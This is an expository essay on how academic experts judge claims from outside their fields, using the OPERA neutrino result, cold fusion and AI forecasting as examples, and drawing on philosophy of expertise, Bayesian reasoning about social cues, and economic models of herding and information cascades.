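# How academic experts decide which outside claims to take seriously, and what past false predictions cost in reputation

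## Why experts judge claims they have not examined

Researchers in every academic field hear more claims from outside it than they have the time or training to check. An economist reads that a new battery will transform the energy supply, or a biologist hears that machines may soon outperform people at most intellectual work. Each has to take some view of the claim, if only by ignoring it, and usually does so by looking at who makes it, who else accepts it and what became of similar claims before. An expert who endorses a claim that later fails, or who takes up a subject known for past failures, may also lose standing among colleagues.

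### A bet on two unlikely claims

Price (2022), a philosopher of science, recounts in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* how he and a physicist friend compared two pieces of news from Italy in 2011. One came from OPERA, a large experiment at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory. Its physicists had timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, travelling from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and found that they arrived sooner than light would. The other came from Andrea Rossi, an engineer from Bologna, who said he had a reactor that produced commercially useful heat by cold fusion, meaning nuclear reactions at or near room temperature. Cold fusion had had a bad reputation since 1989, when most laboratories failed to reproduce the results that the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons had announced.

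The two friends disagreed about which claim was less improbable. The physicist chose the neutrinos, because respectable scientists had done the work, whereas Rossi was a lone engineer with a somewhat chequered past. Price chose Rossi, because a particle faster than light would overturn a basic principle of relativity, while Rossi needed only some unnoticed way to release energy that physicists already know is locked up in atomic nuclei. The physicist agreed with this comparison of the physics but still gave more weight to who was making the claims. They bet a dinner on it. The physicist would pay if Rossi had something genuine, Price would pay if the neutrino result held, and they would split the bill if both claims proved false.

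OPERA's case looked strong. CERN's press release of September 2011, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, described more than 15,000 neutrino events recorded over a 730 km path, which had been measured to within 20 cm. The neutrinos appeared to exceed the speed of light by 20 parts per million. The team had searched for months for an instrumental fault and now invited other physicists to look for one. A repeat that autumn with much shorter pulses gave the same result. In February 2012, Physics Today's *Bad wiring could be behind superluminal neutrino result* relayed a report of a loose fibre-optic connection between a satellite timing receiver and a computer. Tightening it removed the whole 60-nanosecond discrepancy. By June, four experiments at Gran Sasso had found a speed consistent with that of light. The revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity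 with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) gives a remaining difference of 6.5 nanoseconds, smaller than either of its two margins of error.

Neither OPERA's claim nor Rossi's was made good (Price conceded as much about Rossi in 2019, and acknowledged evidence of dishonesty), so the outcomes don't show whether the physicist, who judged by the people, or Price, who judged by the physics, had the better grounds. OPERA's standing made fraud unlikely and made it likely that any mistake would come to light, as this one did within nine months, but it offered much less protection against a loose cable. But Price did not keep to the physics for long, because a philosopher who cannot run the test has to consider who ran it. By 2015, when he thought Rossi was doing well, he was citing the sound credentials of the physicists who had tested the device and the respectability of Rossi's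 American backer.

### Why nobody can check everything

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985), also a philosopher, treats this as normal for anyone who lives among specialists. He starts from things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. After a losing struggle with first-year calculus, he doubts that he could ever follow some evidence, such as the case for relativity.

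Hardwig considers a person A who has evidence for a proposition *p* and a person B who has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*, because B knows that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. He holds that B's belief in *p* is then rational, even if B could not conduct the inquiry, assess its quality or understand its reasoning. But B's evidence is about A, and the case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A has made it. A chain of people who each rely on the next must end with somebody who has evidence for *p*.

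The main argument for this view is that if beliefs like B's were irrational, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational too, and people would become less rational the more their society knew. Hardwig quotes Kant's advice to think for oneself and finds it unworkable as a general policy. Anyone who followed it on every subject would hold crude and untested opinions on most of them. B can ask a third person, C, whether A is any good, and often should, but B then depends on C as well.

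Even within their own fields, scientists rely on claims they have not examined. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors on the production of short-lived "charmed" particles. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. One of the five groups analysing the results then spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of them. Many contributors to such a paper do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that their results might require. Hardwig adds that researchers rarely repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems suspicious.

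Hardwig does allow a layman to refuse to defer to an expert who may have a stake in the answer, may be lying or hiding a mistake, or may be giving in to pressure from others in the field. These suspicions matter more to laymen than to fellow experts, who can test the argument and need not care so much about who is making it. When experts disagree, Hardwig thinks the layman should suspend judgement or admit to choosing on non-rational grounds.

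This account fits best where the recognised experts have examined the claim in question, and less well where they have dismissed the subject and stopped looking. Somebody who defers to physicists about a new cold fusion experiment may be relying on a chain that ends with people who last studied the matter in 1989. By Hardwig's own condition, that chain supports the verdict on the 1989 experiments and whatever physicists know about nuclear reactions in general, but it gives much weaker support to a verdict on the new experiment.

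### The basic terms

An *outside claim* is one that an expert cannot check in detail because it comes from outside his or her field. A *heterodox claim* is one that most recognised experts on its subject reject or ignore. Many claims are only one of these. Relativity, for example, is an outside claim for a historian, but it is orthodox. Cold fusion is heterodox and also an outside claim for a biologist.

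A *social cue* is information about the people behind a claim (their credentials, affiliation, allies or manner) that someone uses in place of evidence for the claim. The biologist Jerry Coyne openly relied on one in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015), his response to an essay by Price. He called the question "above my pay grade" and deferred for now to the scientific consensus that cold fusion does not exist. He also pointed out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that the process should produce. This evidence is hard to separate from the social cue, since a biologist presumably knows about the missing gamma rays because physicists have reported them.

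A *track record* is how often a person's or group's earlier checkable claims turned out right. A professor with excellent credentials can have a poor one. When a claimant has no track record, an expert can fall back on the *base rate*, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out true. This rate is probably low for fringe ideas in science. Even Price and his colleagues, in a grant application defending unconventional thinkers, conceded that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded.

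Experts can make two kinds of error when judging a claim. A *false positive* is accepting a false claim, as any physicist who believed the neutrino result in September 2011 did. A *false negative* is dismissing a true one. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for saying that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel prize for the discovery. Patients presumably waited longer than necessary for better treatment. Given the same evidence, an expert who accepts claims more readily will make fewer false negatives but more false positives. How readily to accept them depends on how much harm each error does. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, compares emergency rooms with courts. Doctors investigate many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack so that they miss as few real ones as possible, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting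 the innocent.

### Attention, belief and public stance

Someone who comes across an outside claim has to decide whether to spend time on it, whether to believe it, and whether to let others see them treat it as an open question. People often confuse these decisions, for instance when they assume that a colleague who is curious about an idea believes it.

A claim can be worth investigating even if it is probably false. Suppose investigating it takes effort worth *c* and would bring a benefit worth *V* if the claim were true. Investigating is then worthwhile on average whenever the probability that the claim is true is greater than *c*/*V*. If the benefit is twenty times the effort, the threshold is 5 per cent, the same figure Price suggests as a generous threshold for giving cold fusion serious attention. His bets with critics about whether Rossi or another inventor would succeed used a much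 higher standard, evidence good enough for more than 50 per cent confidence. Someone can consistently think that a claim meets the first standard but not the second.

The critics accepted the principle but denied that cold fusion came anywhere near 5 per cent, and Price replied that many of them had not looked at the recent work. Both sides have a point, and the threshold does not settle the dispute, because an expert must estimate the probability before deciding whether to look, with little to go on except social cues, base rates and general background knowledge. Price also argues that a false positive does very little harm in a case like this, since it wastes only some time and money. That seems fair for a single claim, but an expert who investigated every unlikely claim would soon have no time for anything else.

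Belief depends on evidence, including indirect evidence of the kind Hardwig describes, and an expert can keep a belief private. Reputation acts most directly on an expert's public stance, because colleagues can see it. They cannot easily penalise a physicist for an unspoken opinion about cold fusion, or for an evening spent reading about it, but they can react to a lecture, a grant application or a thesis topic offered to a student. Price calls a subject a *reputation trap* when it is so discredited that showing interest in it damages a scientist's standing. He writes that the danger falls on anyone who is *seen* to approach such a subject with an open mind. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2025), in *Gatekeeping*, similarly observe that scientists came to regard the claims of Fleischmann and Pons as disreputable as well as false. The distinction matters because a scientist can ask questions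 about an ordinary false claim without anyone thinking the worse of him.

Price is not a neutral source, since he came to think cold fusion is probably real and draws heavily on his own experience and that of people who work on it. But the neutrino episode suggests that how much a public stance damages a reputation depends on who takes it. OPERA's physicists published a result that contradicted relativity, without insisting that it was right, and CERN's research director called this good scientific practice. A lone engineer would probably not have received the same response.

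Public caution also indirectly affects which claims experts study and what outsiders believe. Sustained work on a claim takes money, equipment and students, so it is difficult to do in secret. If experts who privately consider a question open keep quiet, an outsider who asks around will hear mostly from those who consider it closed, and may reasonably defer to a consensus that is weaker than it seems.

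### Why artificial intelligence is the main example, and what the evidence can show

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has an unusually long record of both problems. Some early researchers made confident public forecasts that failed, and the field later went through *AI winters*, periods when disappointed expectations reduced its funding and standing. Most academics now have to judge new claims about AI from the outside. Some of these claims are about how soon *human-level AI*, a machine able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, might arrive. Another is *AI risk*, the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. The failed forecasts give experts a reason to discount the new claims, though how good a reason is debatable. People who study such risks have been openly concerned about reputation. In 2012, while planning what became Cambridge's Centre for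 the Study of Existential Risk, Price told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of its subjects seemed "a bit flakey" to others. Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project was important. The founders decided to lend these neglected subjects the good name of Cambridge and of their distinguished supporters, using one social cue to counter another. In 2017 the centre held a workshop that included AI risk among its controversial fields, alongside cold fusion. However, AI is a single field with exceptional publicity and, at times, exceptional funding, so its experience may not hold for other fields, such as geology.

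Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has different uses. Theoretical models can show when it is worth trusting a cue or keeping quiet under certain assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause. If an editor sends reviewers the same manuscript, randomly assigning a famous name or an unknown one, a difference in their verdicts larger than chance would produce must come from the name. However, those reviewers have agreed to read a manuscript, while most outside claims get a glance at best. Publication data, such as citation counts before and after a retraction, can cover many real careers, but scientists whose papers fail may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Historical documents establish what people predicted and when, which matters because people tend to remember old forecasts as better or more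 extreme than they were. The documents cannot show how a field would have fared if its founders had been more modest. Surveys and interviews collect experts' own accounts of their reasons, but few people will volunteer that they dismissed an idea for fear of their colleagues, and some may not realize they did. A single case can show only that something happens. The dinner bet shows that a physicist can grant the point about the physics and still judge the claim by the people behind it, but not how many other physicists would do the same.

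## Theory: when it is reasonable to rely on social cues

The physicist in Price's bet gave weight to who was making each claim, and on Hardwig's view that can be rational. But when experts contradict each other, Hardwig advises the listener only to suspend judgement or admit that his choice has no rational basis. Goldman (2001), also a philosopher, argues in *Experts* that the listener can sometimes justify choosing one expert over another. He imagines a novice who listens to two supposed experts and has no opinions of his own about their subject, or none that he trusts enough to decide between them. Goldman asks what could give this novice good reason to believe one of them rather than the other.

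Specialists have an easier time judging one another. A scientist can compare a colleague's opinions with her own, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. She can then rely on the colleagues who do well to judge people she knows less about. An academic who hears an outside claim is usually somewhere between the novice and the specialist. A statistician may not know whether a blood test measures the right protein, but she can tell whether the trial was big enough to show anything.

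### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman thinks a novice faced with two experts who disagree might learn something from their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified judges rate them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices find it hard to use technical arguments because most of the premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. A novice can still watch how the argument goes. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more about the subject. Goldman puts much less trust in quick, smooth replies, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. An academic from a neighbouring field can follow more of the argument than a novice can, so arguments are more useful to her. But Goldman assumes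 that the two experts argue with each other, and specialists who reject a heterodox claim often don't reply to it. An outsider then sees a detailed case on one side and silence on the other, and can't easily tell whether the specialists have no answer or have never read the case.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. Established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the authorities consider fundamental. A doctorate in physics is therefore good evidence that someone can do physics as other physicists do it. It is much weaker evidence in a dispute about whether the accepted methods are sound, because everyone with the doctorate learned those methods.

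A source's interests are often easier to discover than its competence. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The comparison does not show whether the money swayed the researchers or whether companies sponsored studies of drugs they already expected to do well. Either way, a favourable conclusion is weaker evidence when a drug company sponsored the study, and an unfavourable one is probably stronger evidence. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to allow for, because if its researchers habitually exaggerate their findings to win funding, asking a second one won't help.

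Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. A novice who can't judge a field's current claims can still check some of its past ones, because a claim can be esoteric now and obvious later. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can see that a repaired car runs again. Luck rarely explains a run of such successes. A doctor who picks the right drug, for example, has picked it from thousands. Once a few experts have proved themselves, the novice can also place some trust in the people they have trained or vouch for.

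Goldman admits that a novice can only occasionally find out an expert's track record. A juror, for example, cannot independently investigate the expert witnesses. Experts in some fields also make few predictions that an outsider could check, so they have no such record to show, however good they are.

### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman objects to simply going with the side that has more experts. His argument starts with a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing further by polling the disciples, even though they are exactly as reliable as the guru.

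More generally, suppose that an expert X believes a hypothesis H and a second expert, Y, agrees. Y's agreement is extra evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. In words, Y must be more likely to go along with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Y need not be a slavish follower for this to fail. If Y would agree with X 80 per cent of the time whether or not X was right, Y's agreement is worth nothing. Y can meet the condition by running a separate experiment, or by going through X's reasons and being ready to reject them. Goldman therefore thinks that a small group of reliable experts who reached their views separately can outweigh a larger group who did not. He would not side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

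The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that experts are independent and simply count them. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have so often learned from the same third party. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by numbers is often a bad idea but denies that agreement without independence is always worthless, and argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. People choose whom to follow, and if they tend to choose teachers who have been right before, a large following is some evidence that the teacher is reliable. This is compatible with Goldman's inequality, since such followers are more likely to have gathered around someone who is right. An outsider should therefore ask how people came to agree, and not assume that copied opinions have no value as evidence.

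*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), gives a reason to be wary of judging a claim by how many scientists accept it. It uses the term *core-set* for the scientists, perhaps a dozen, whose experiments or theoretical work are directly relevant to a controversy. Members of the core-set hear every counter-argument and are slow to become certain. Scientists just outside it rely on simplified accounts from journals, colleagues and the media, and generally become certain first. If a thousand physicists reject a claim because they heard that a few laboratories could not reproduce it, their agreement adds very little to what those laboratories found.

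### What a cue does to a small probability

Even a good cue may leave a claim very unlikely to be true. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true once an expert has noticed a cue:

P(true | cue) = P(cue | true) × P(true) / [P(cue | true) × P(true) + P(cue | false) × P(false)]

Suppose that one outside claim in 1,000 is true. Suppose also that some cue, such as a post at a well-known university, accompanies 50 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. These figures are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Out of 100,000 claims:

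| | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the cue | 50 | 4,995 | 1.0 per cent |
| Without the cue | 50 | 94,905 | 0.05 per cent |

The cue is ten times as common among true claims as among false ones, so it multiplies the odds that a claim is true by ten, from 1 to 999 up to 10 to 999. The claim is still about 99 per cent likely to be false. The result depends just as much on the base rate, which experts often know less about. If one claim in 100 were true, a claim with the same cue would be about 9 per cent likely to be true.

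An expert who considers only the claims with the cue can ignore 95 per cent of all claims, but she also misses half of the true ones. A cue about content can work in a similar way. *Automating the Horae* (2016) describes software that the preprint server arXiv uses to match papers to subject categories by their words. Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, noticed that papers the software could not place were often fringe work. But the software does not check whether a paper is correct, and it might also fail to place an original paper that combined two fields.

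Suppose that the claim has also appeared in a serious newspaper, and that newspaper coverage on its own is as good a cue as the university post. If the two cues were independent among true claims and among false ones, the odds would be multiplied by ten again, giving 100 to 999, or 9 per cent. But reporters look for professors at well-known universities, so the cues tend to occur together. Suppose that, among claims with the university cue, 90 per cent of the true ones and 60 per cent of the false ones get into the newspaper. Coverage is then only one and a half times as common among the true ones, and the probability rises from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. An expert who treated the cues as independent would overestimate the probability about sixfold. If reporters covered everything that such professors said, the coverage would add no evidence, just as the opinions of the guru's disciples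 add none.

### When a claim is worth examining

A claim with a 1 per cent chance of being true is worth examining only if that chance exceeds the threshold, which is again *c*/*V*, the time needed to examine the claim divided by the benefit if it is true. This is because an expert spends the time on every claim she examines but benefits only from the true ones. If the examination takes ten hours, a true claim must be worth more than 1,000 hours of her ordinary work. This matches the table, where examining all 5,045 claims with the cue would take 50,450 hours and turn up 50 true ones, or about 1,000 hours per true claim, compared with about 19,000 hours for claims without the cue.

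This calculation assumes that the person checking a claim always judges it correctly. If she recognised only half of the true claims, the threshold would double. The calculation also does not specify who benefits. A discovery may be worth a great deal to the public but little to the person who spent ten hours checking it, especially if being seen to check it would harm her reputation.

She can lower the threshold a lot by examining claims in stages. Suppose that half an hour's reading lets her discard 90 per cent of the false claims that have the cue, but also leads her to discard 10 per cent of the true ones. She would then give the full ten hours to about 545 claims, 45 of them true. The two stages together would take about 8,000 hours, or a little under 180 for each true claim found.

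A claim can be probably false and still worth examining. A claim with a 1 per cent chance of being true that would be worth 5,000 hours if true justifies ten hours of examination, while one with a 60 per cent chance that would be worth only ten hours does not. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, give an example in which only the stakes change. Physicists have rejected the existence of strong fluxes of gravitational waves. If someone now suggested that such waves, combined with the effects of living near power lines, might cause cancer, physicists would have no new reason to believe the waves exist, but politicians might have to take the possibility more seriously.

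The rule is easy to abuse, because a claimant can raise *V* just by promising more. The expert has to estimate the benefit herself, and she should assume a lower base rate for more extravagant promises.

### Judging specialists without sharing their skill

Collins and Evans distinguish several levels of knowledge an outsider might use to make this estimate. Someone with *contributory expertise* can do the work of a field. Someone with *interactional expertise* cannot do the work but knows enough to hold an interesting conversation with those who can, as a sociologist may after years among physicists. *Referred expertise* is experience of contributing to one field, applied to another. Managers of large physics projects have it if they once did research in a related science, because they know what making a technical contribution involves.

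People with none of these can still practise what Collins and Evans call *discrimination*, judging claims mainly by social knowledge. They can ask whether the claimant belongs to the right networks, has relevant experience, seems honest, and has made unreliable claims before. They can also notice when a claim contradicts itself or is suspiciously convenient for the person making it.

Collins and Evans use cold fusion to show how far social cues can take people. Most reasonably literate people "know" that scientists tried it and found that it didn't work. They picked up from the media that mainstream scientists had reached a consensus. They did not learn this by comparing credentials, since Fleischmann was immensely well qualified and still believed in cold fusion. Collins and Evans remark that even an excellent scientist from another planet could not make this judgement, because he would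 not have followed the news. People can use this sort of discrimination to recognize that a consensus exists, but they still have to decide how often such a consensus is right.

Local experience can help people judge more accurately whom to believe. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, sheep farmers there distrusted statements from the authorities at the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant more than a stranger would have, because they had dealt with those authorities for years. The farmers also knew things about sheep and rainwater on those hills that were directly relevant to limiting the damage. Government scientists were reluctant to take their advice, a mistake that anyone judging by formal qualifications would also have made.

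Collins and Evans conclude that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialities, and group them with the general public. This seems a little too strong. A physicist has better grounds than most people for rejecting a perpetual motion machine, whoever built it, and the idea of referred expertise implies that some skill carries over between fields. A fairer conclusion is that scientists' advantage shrinks as the question moves further from their own work, and that a scientific title does not show by how much.

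### Experts outside their own fields

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) describes as *trespassing* what experts in one field do when they pass judgement in another where they lack expertise. His main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, a double Nobel laureate who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and concluded that they were false. Ballantyne holds that expertise requires both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions need evidence or skills from several fields, so an outsider has no single field to defer to. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the end-Cretaceous extinction, and a specialist in any one of these subjects may be trespassing when she answers with confidence.

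Ballantyne's argument applies to experts who dismiss a claim as well as to those who make one. He considers three defences a trespasser might offer: that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills, that her own evidence settles the question, or that her skills carry over. An expert who dismisses a claim is usually relying on the first defence. Ballantyne accepts it in the case of astrology, but points out that declaring a field worthless is far easier than reliably recognising that it is. Many philosophers from other specialities have told him that a famous problem in his own, the theory of knowledge, is a waste of time. The second defence is rarely plausible while informed people are still arguing about the question.

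Against the third he cites psychological research on whether skills transfer. In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But people can fail to apply a skill when the setting changes slightly. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street failed similar sums on paper at school. In a study of how people interpret documents about a battle of the American Revolution, specialists in American history did best, but other historians beat high school students. Much of this research involved children or short puzzles, so it provides little direct evidence of how well a physicist would judge a claim in biology. The historians are the closest comparison, and their results suggest that some skill transfers between neighbouring specialities.

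In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have allowed. They add that a justified trespasser must know whom to defer to and must take the field's opinions and debates very seriously. In the blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Ballantyne partly answers this by defining a field by its questions rather than its departments or degrees. But someone still has to decide which evidence is relevant to a question, and the established specialists have an interest in that decision.

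An expert still need not be neutral about every outside claim. If 99 per cent of similar claims are false, she can reasonably think that a new one is 99 per cent likely to be false, but she has no basis for saying what is wrong with it. Ballantyne also thinks it is often appropriate to investigate a question in another field, which he distinguishes from holding a confident opinion about it. He suggests that trespassers work with colleagues from the other field, who can test an answer before anyone relies on it.

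### Whose track record counts

An expert who says "we've heard this before" may be thinking of the record of the claimant, the field or the topic. An old failure of any of these kinds counts against a new claim only if false claims are more likely than true ones to follow such failures. Suppose 80 per cent of people who make false claims of some kind have failed before, compared with 40 per cent of those who make true ones. If a claim has a 1 per cent probability of being true, learning that the claimant has failed before lowers it to about 0.5 per cent. If the figures are instead 95 and 90 per cent, because nearly everyone who works on the problem has failed at some point, learning of a failure hardly changes the probability.

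A claimant's record matters most when others have to take his word for something, such as data only he has seen. It matters less if he offers a proof that anyone competent can check. The record must also concern similar work. Ballantyne compares the trespasser to a classical pianist who says he can play bebop without having studied jazz. The pianist should have to play some before anyone believes him. Pauling's success in chemistry was a poor guide to his judgement about vitamins, and by the same reasoning, his failure with vitamins is little reason to distrust his chemistry.

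The field's record matters when a claim depends on methods that its members share. Collins and Evans separate the quality of a field from a person's skill within it. An astrologer can be highly skilled by other astrologers' standards and still produce inaccurate horoscopes. The field's record also helps in judging a newcomer who has no record yet, though it can be unfair to someone who has abandoned the methods that failed.

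The topic's record is the easiest to remember and often the least informative, because people who worked on the same topic may have nothing in common except what they hoped to find. An old failure is weak evidence against a new claim if the cause of that failure is gone. If earlier researchers failed because their instruments were too crude, an attempt with better ones deserves a fresh estimate, and the claimant should be able to explain what has changed. Similarly, someone who wrongly predicts the date of an eclipse three times is clearly bad at predicting eclipses, but that is no evidence that there will never be one. If he said each time that it would come within a year, the failures are also evidence against an eclipse in any of those years, and perhaps against one soon afterward, but not much against one a century later.

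A disreputable topic's record may also look worse than it was, because ideas that succeed stop counting as disreputable. Doctors now regard the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers as ordinary medicine, so someone listing failed fringe ideas would probably not think to count it as a success. An expert can also count the same failures twice. If she used the outcomes of earlier claims on a topic to estimate that a new one has a one in 1,000 chance of being true, her estimate already includes the topic's bad record, and she should not lower it again because the topic is disreputable.

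## Theory: how concern for reputation changes what experts say

Outsiders who rely on experts learn only what the experts are willing to say. An expert who has judged a claim correctly may still keep quiet, go along with colleagues he believes are wrong, or say something bolder than his evidence supports. Economists have modelled all of these choices, but usually for investors, policy advisers or economic forecasters, so most conclusions about scientists drawn from these models rest on analogy.

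### What a warning earns the person who gives it

Suppose an expert sees a 5 per cent risk of a flood that would cost society 1,000 units. If he gives a warning, society spends 10 units on barriers that prevent the loss. The expected net benefit is 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40 units, so he ought to speak up. By the same calculation, society gains from a warning whenever the risk of this flood is above 1 per cent.

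Now suppose that he personally gains 5 units of credit if the flood comes and loses 1 if it doesn't. His expected return is

0.05 × 5 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.7

An expert who warns of a 5 per cent risk loses reputation on average, even if the credit for a correct warning is five times the blame for a false alarm, because 19 out of 20 such warnings come to nothing. To break even, he would need the credit to be 19 times the blame. At five times, he breaks even only when the risk is one in six. He will therefore stay silent about every risk between 1 per cent and about 17 per cent, although society would benefit from hearing about all of them.

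These numbers are invented, and they leave out what happens to an expert who says nothing. If people blamed him for his silence after a flood and he lost 14 units as a result, he would break even by giving the warning. But when every expert has kept quiet, no single one stands out for blame. The example also assumes that people can see whether the danger was real. People can still see a flood when there are barriers, but if engineers repair a bridge that might have collapsed, nobody finds out whether it would have, and the person who warned them may get no credit.

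Colleagues could remove the problem by judging him on whether 5 per cent was a reasonable estimate. But they would need a long record of his warnings to do that, because one dry year is almost no evidence either way. Experiments are needed to show how harshly people treat a failed warning in practice.

### Why it is cheaper to be wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, asked why managers sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. They concluded that copying is inefficient for society but can be rational for a manager who worries about his reputation in the labour market.

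In Scharfstein and Stein's model, some managers are able and receive useful private information, while the rest receive only noise. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which are which. In a published comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen note that Scharfstein and Stein thought it essential to assume that able managers' information is correlated. Able managers then tend to be right together, or wrong together when something unpredictable happens, so agreeing with another manager is itself a sign of ability.

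Some made-up numbers show how strong this effect can be. Half of all experts are able, and they all see the same evidence, which points to the truth 80 per cent of the time. The others might as well toss a coin. Ann gives her opinion, and then Ben gives his. Observers, who assume that both are sincere, work out how likely it is that Ben is able. They start at 50 per cent and revise their estimate once they know the truth:

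| | Ben turns out right | Ben turns out wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben agreed with Ann | 65 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Ben disagreed with Ann | 53 per cent | 13 per cent |

Ben's reputation hardly suffers if he and Ann are both wrong, but it collapses if he is wrong alone. He even gains more by being right with Ann than by being right against her. If his evidence contradicts her opinion, each answer is equally likely to be right, because he doesn't know which of them is able. Agreeing with her would leave his reputation at 56 per cent on average, compared with 33 per cent if he followed his own evidence. Agreeing would be better for his reputation even if he had further reasons, unknown to the observers, to be 85 per cent sure that she was wrong. Observers who expect this will stop giving him credit for agreeing, but they still won't learn what his evidence was.

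Ottaviani and Sørensen show that herding does not require correlated information, except in degenerate cases. Even if able experts have separate evidence, the first expert's opinion changes which answer looks more likely, and the next expert wants people to think he saw evidence for the likelier answer. Herding could therefore also occur among scientists who use different methods and data.

On this model, an expert who privately sees some merit in a claim that his colleagues reject will often reject it too, because if it later proves true, he shares the embarrassment with his whole field. For example, few people could now name the doctors who dismissed Marshall and Warren's bacterium. Economists have looked for this kind of herding mainly among fund managers and financial analysts, whose decisions are dated, involve numbers and can be compared with outcomes. Herding is much harder to detect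 among scientists, who seldom put their private opinions on record. Agreement alone is weak evidence of herding, because experts who honestly assess the same good evidence will also agree.

### Cascades

Unlike Ben, people in an *information cascade* don't hide what they know, but the group still loses most of its information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, define a cascade as a situation where someone who has watched others choose does best to copy them regardless of his own information. They assume that people choose one at a time in a fixed order, and that each has one private piece of evidence, or signal. Everyone can see the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Reputation plays no part, since each person only wants to be right.

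In a simple example, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each expert gets a signal about it that is right two times in three. An expert whose evidence is balanced overall follows his own signal.

1. The first expert has only her own signal and follows it.
2. The second can infer her signal from her choice. If his own matches it, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts with hers, the evidence is balanced and he follows his own. Either way, his choice reveals his signal.
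3. If the first two agreed, the third sees two signals on one side and has at most one on the other. He joins them whatever his own signal is. His choice tells the fourth expert nothing, so the fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.
4. If the first two disagreed, their signals cancel out and the third expert starts afresh.

Both members of a pair are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they split and the process begins again. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability

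(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

or one time in five. Bikhchandani and colleagues have people with balanced evidence toss a coin instead. This raises the figure to two in seven, because two matching choices may then reflect only one signal.

Copying helps, since a lone expert would be wrong one time in three. But a cascade of a thousand experts is only slightly more reliable than a majority vote among five who have not heard one another's views, and that vote would be wrong 21 per cent of the time. If 101 experts wrote down their signals before talking and took a vote, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand. Cascades also start quickly. More than 98 per cent of groups have one by the time ten experts have chosen. An outsider who counted the experts on each side would greatly overestimate the evidence, as in Goldman's example of the guru and his disciples.

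Bikhchandani and colleagues apply this to science. They predict that the adoption of a theory depends on the reputation of its early advocates, because even physicists take many theories on trust. If the best-informed person chooses first, the second person copies her and the cascade begins at once, so everyone relies on her evidence alone. Later experts would learn more if the first were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second would then use his own evidence.

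Journals provide another example. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who knows of two rejections should lean further. Acceptances cannot build up in the same way, because the first one ends the process. This assumes that referees hear about earlier rejections, which authors have good reason not to mention.

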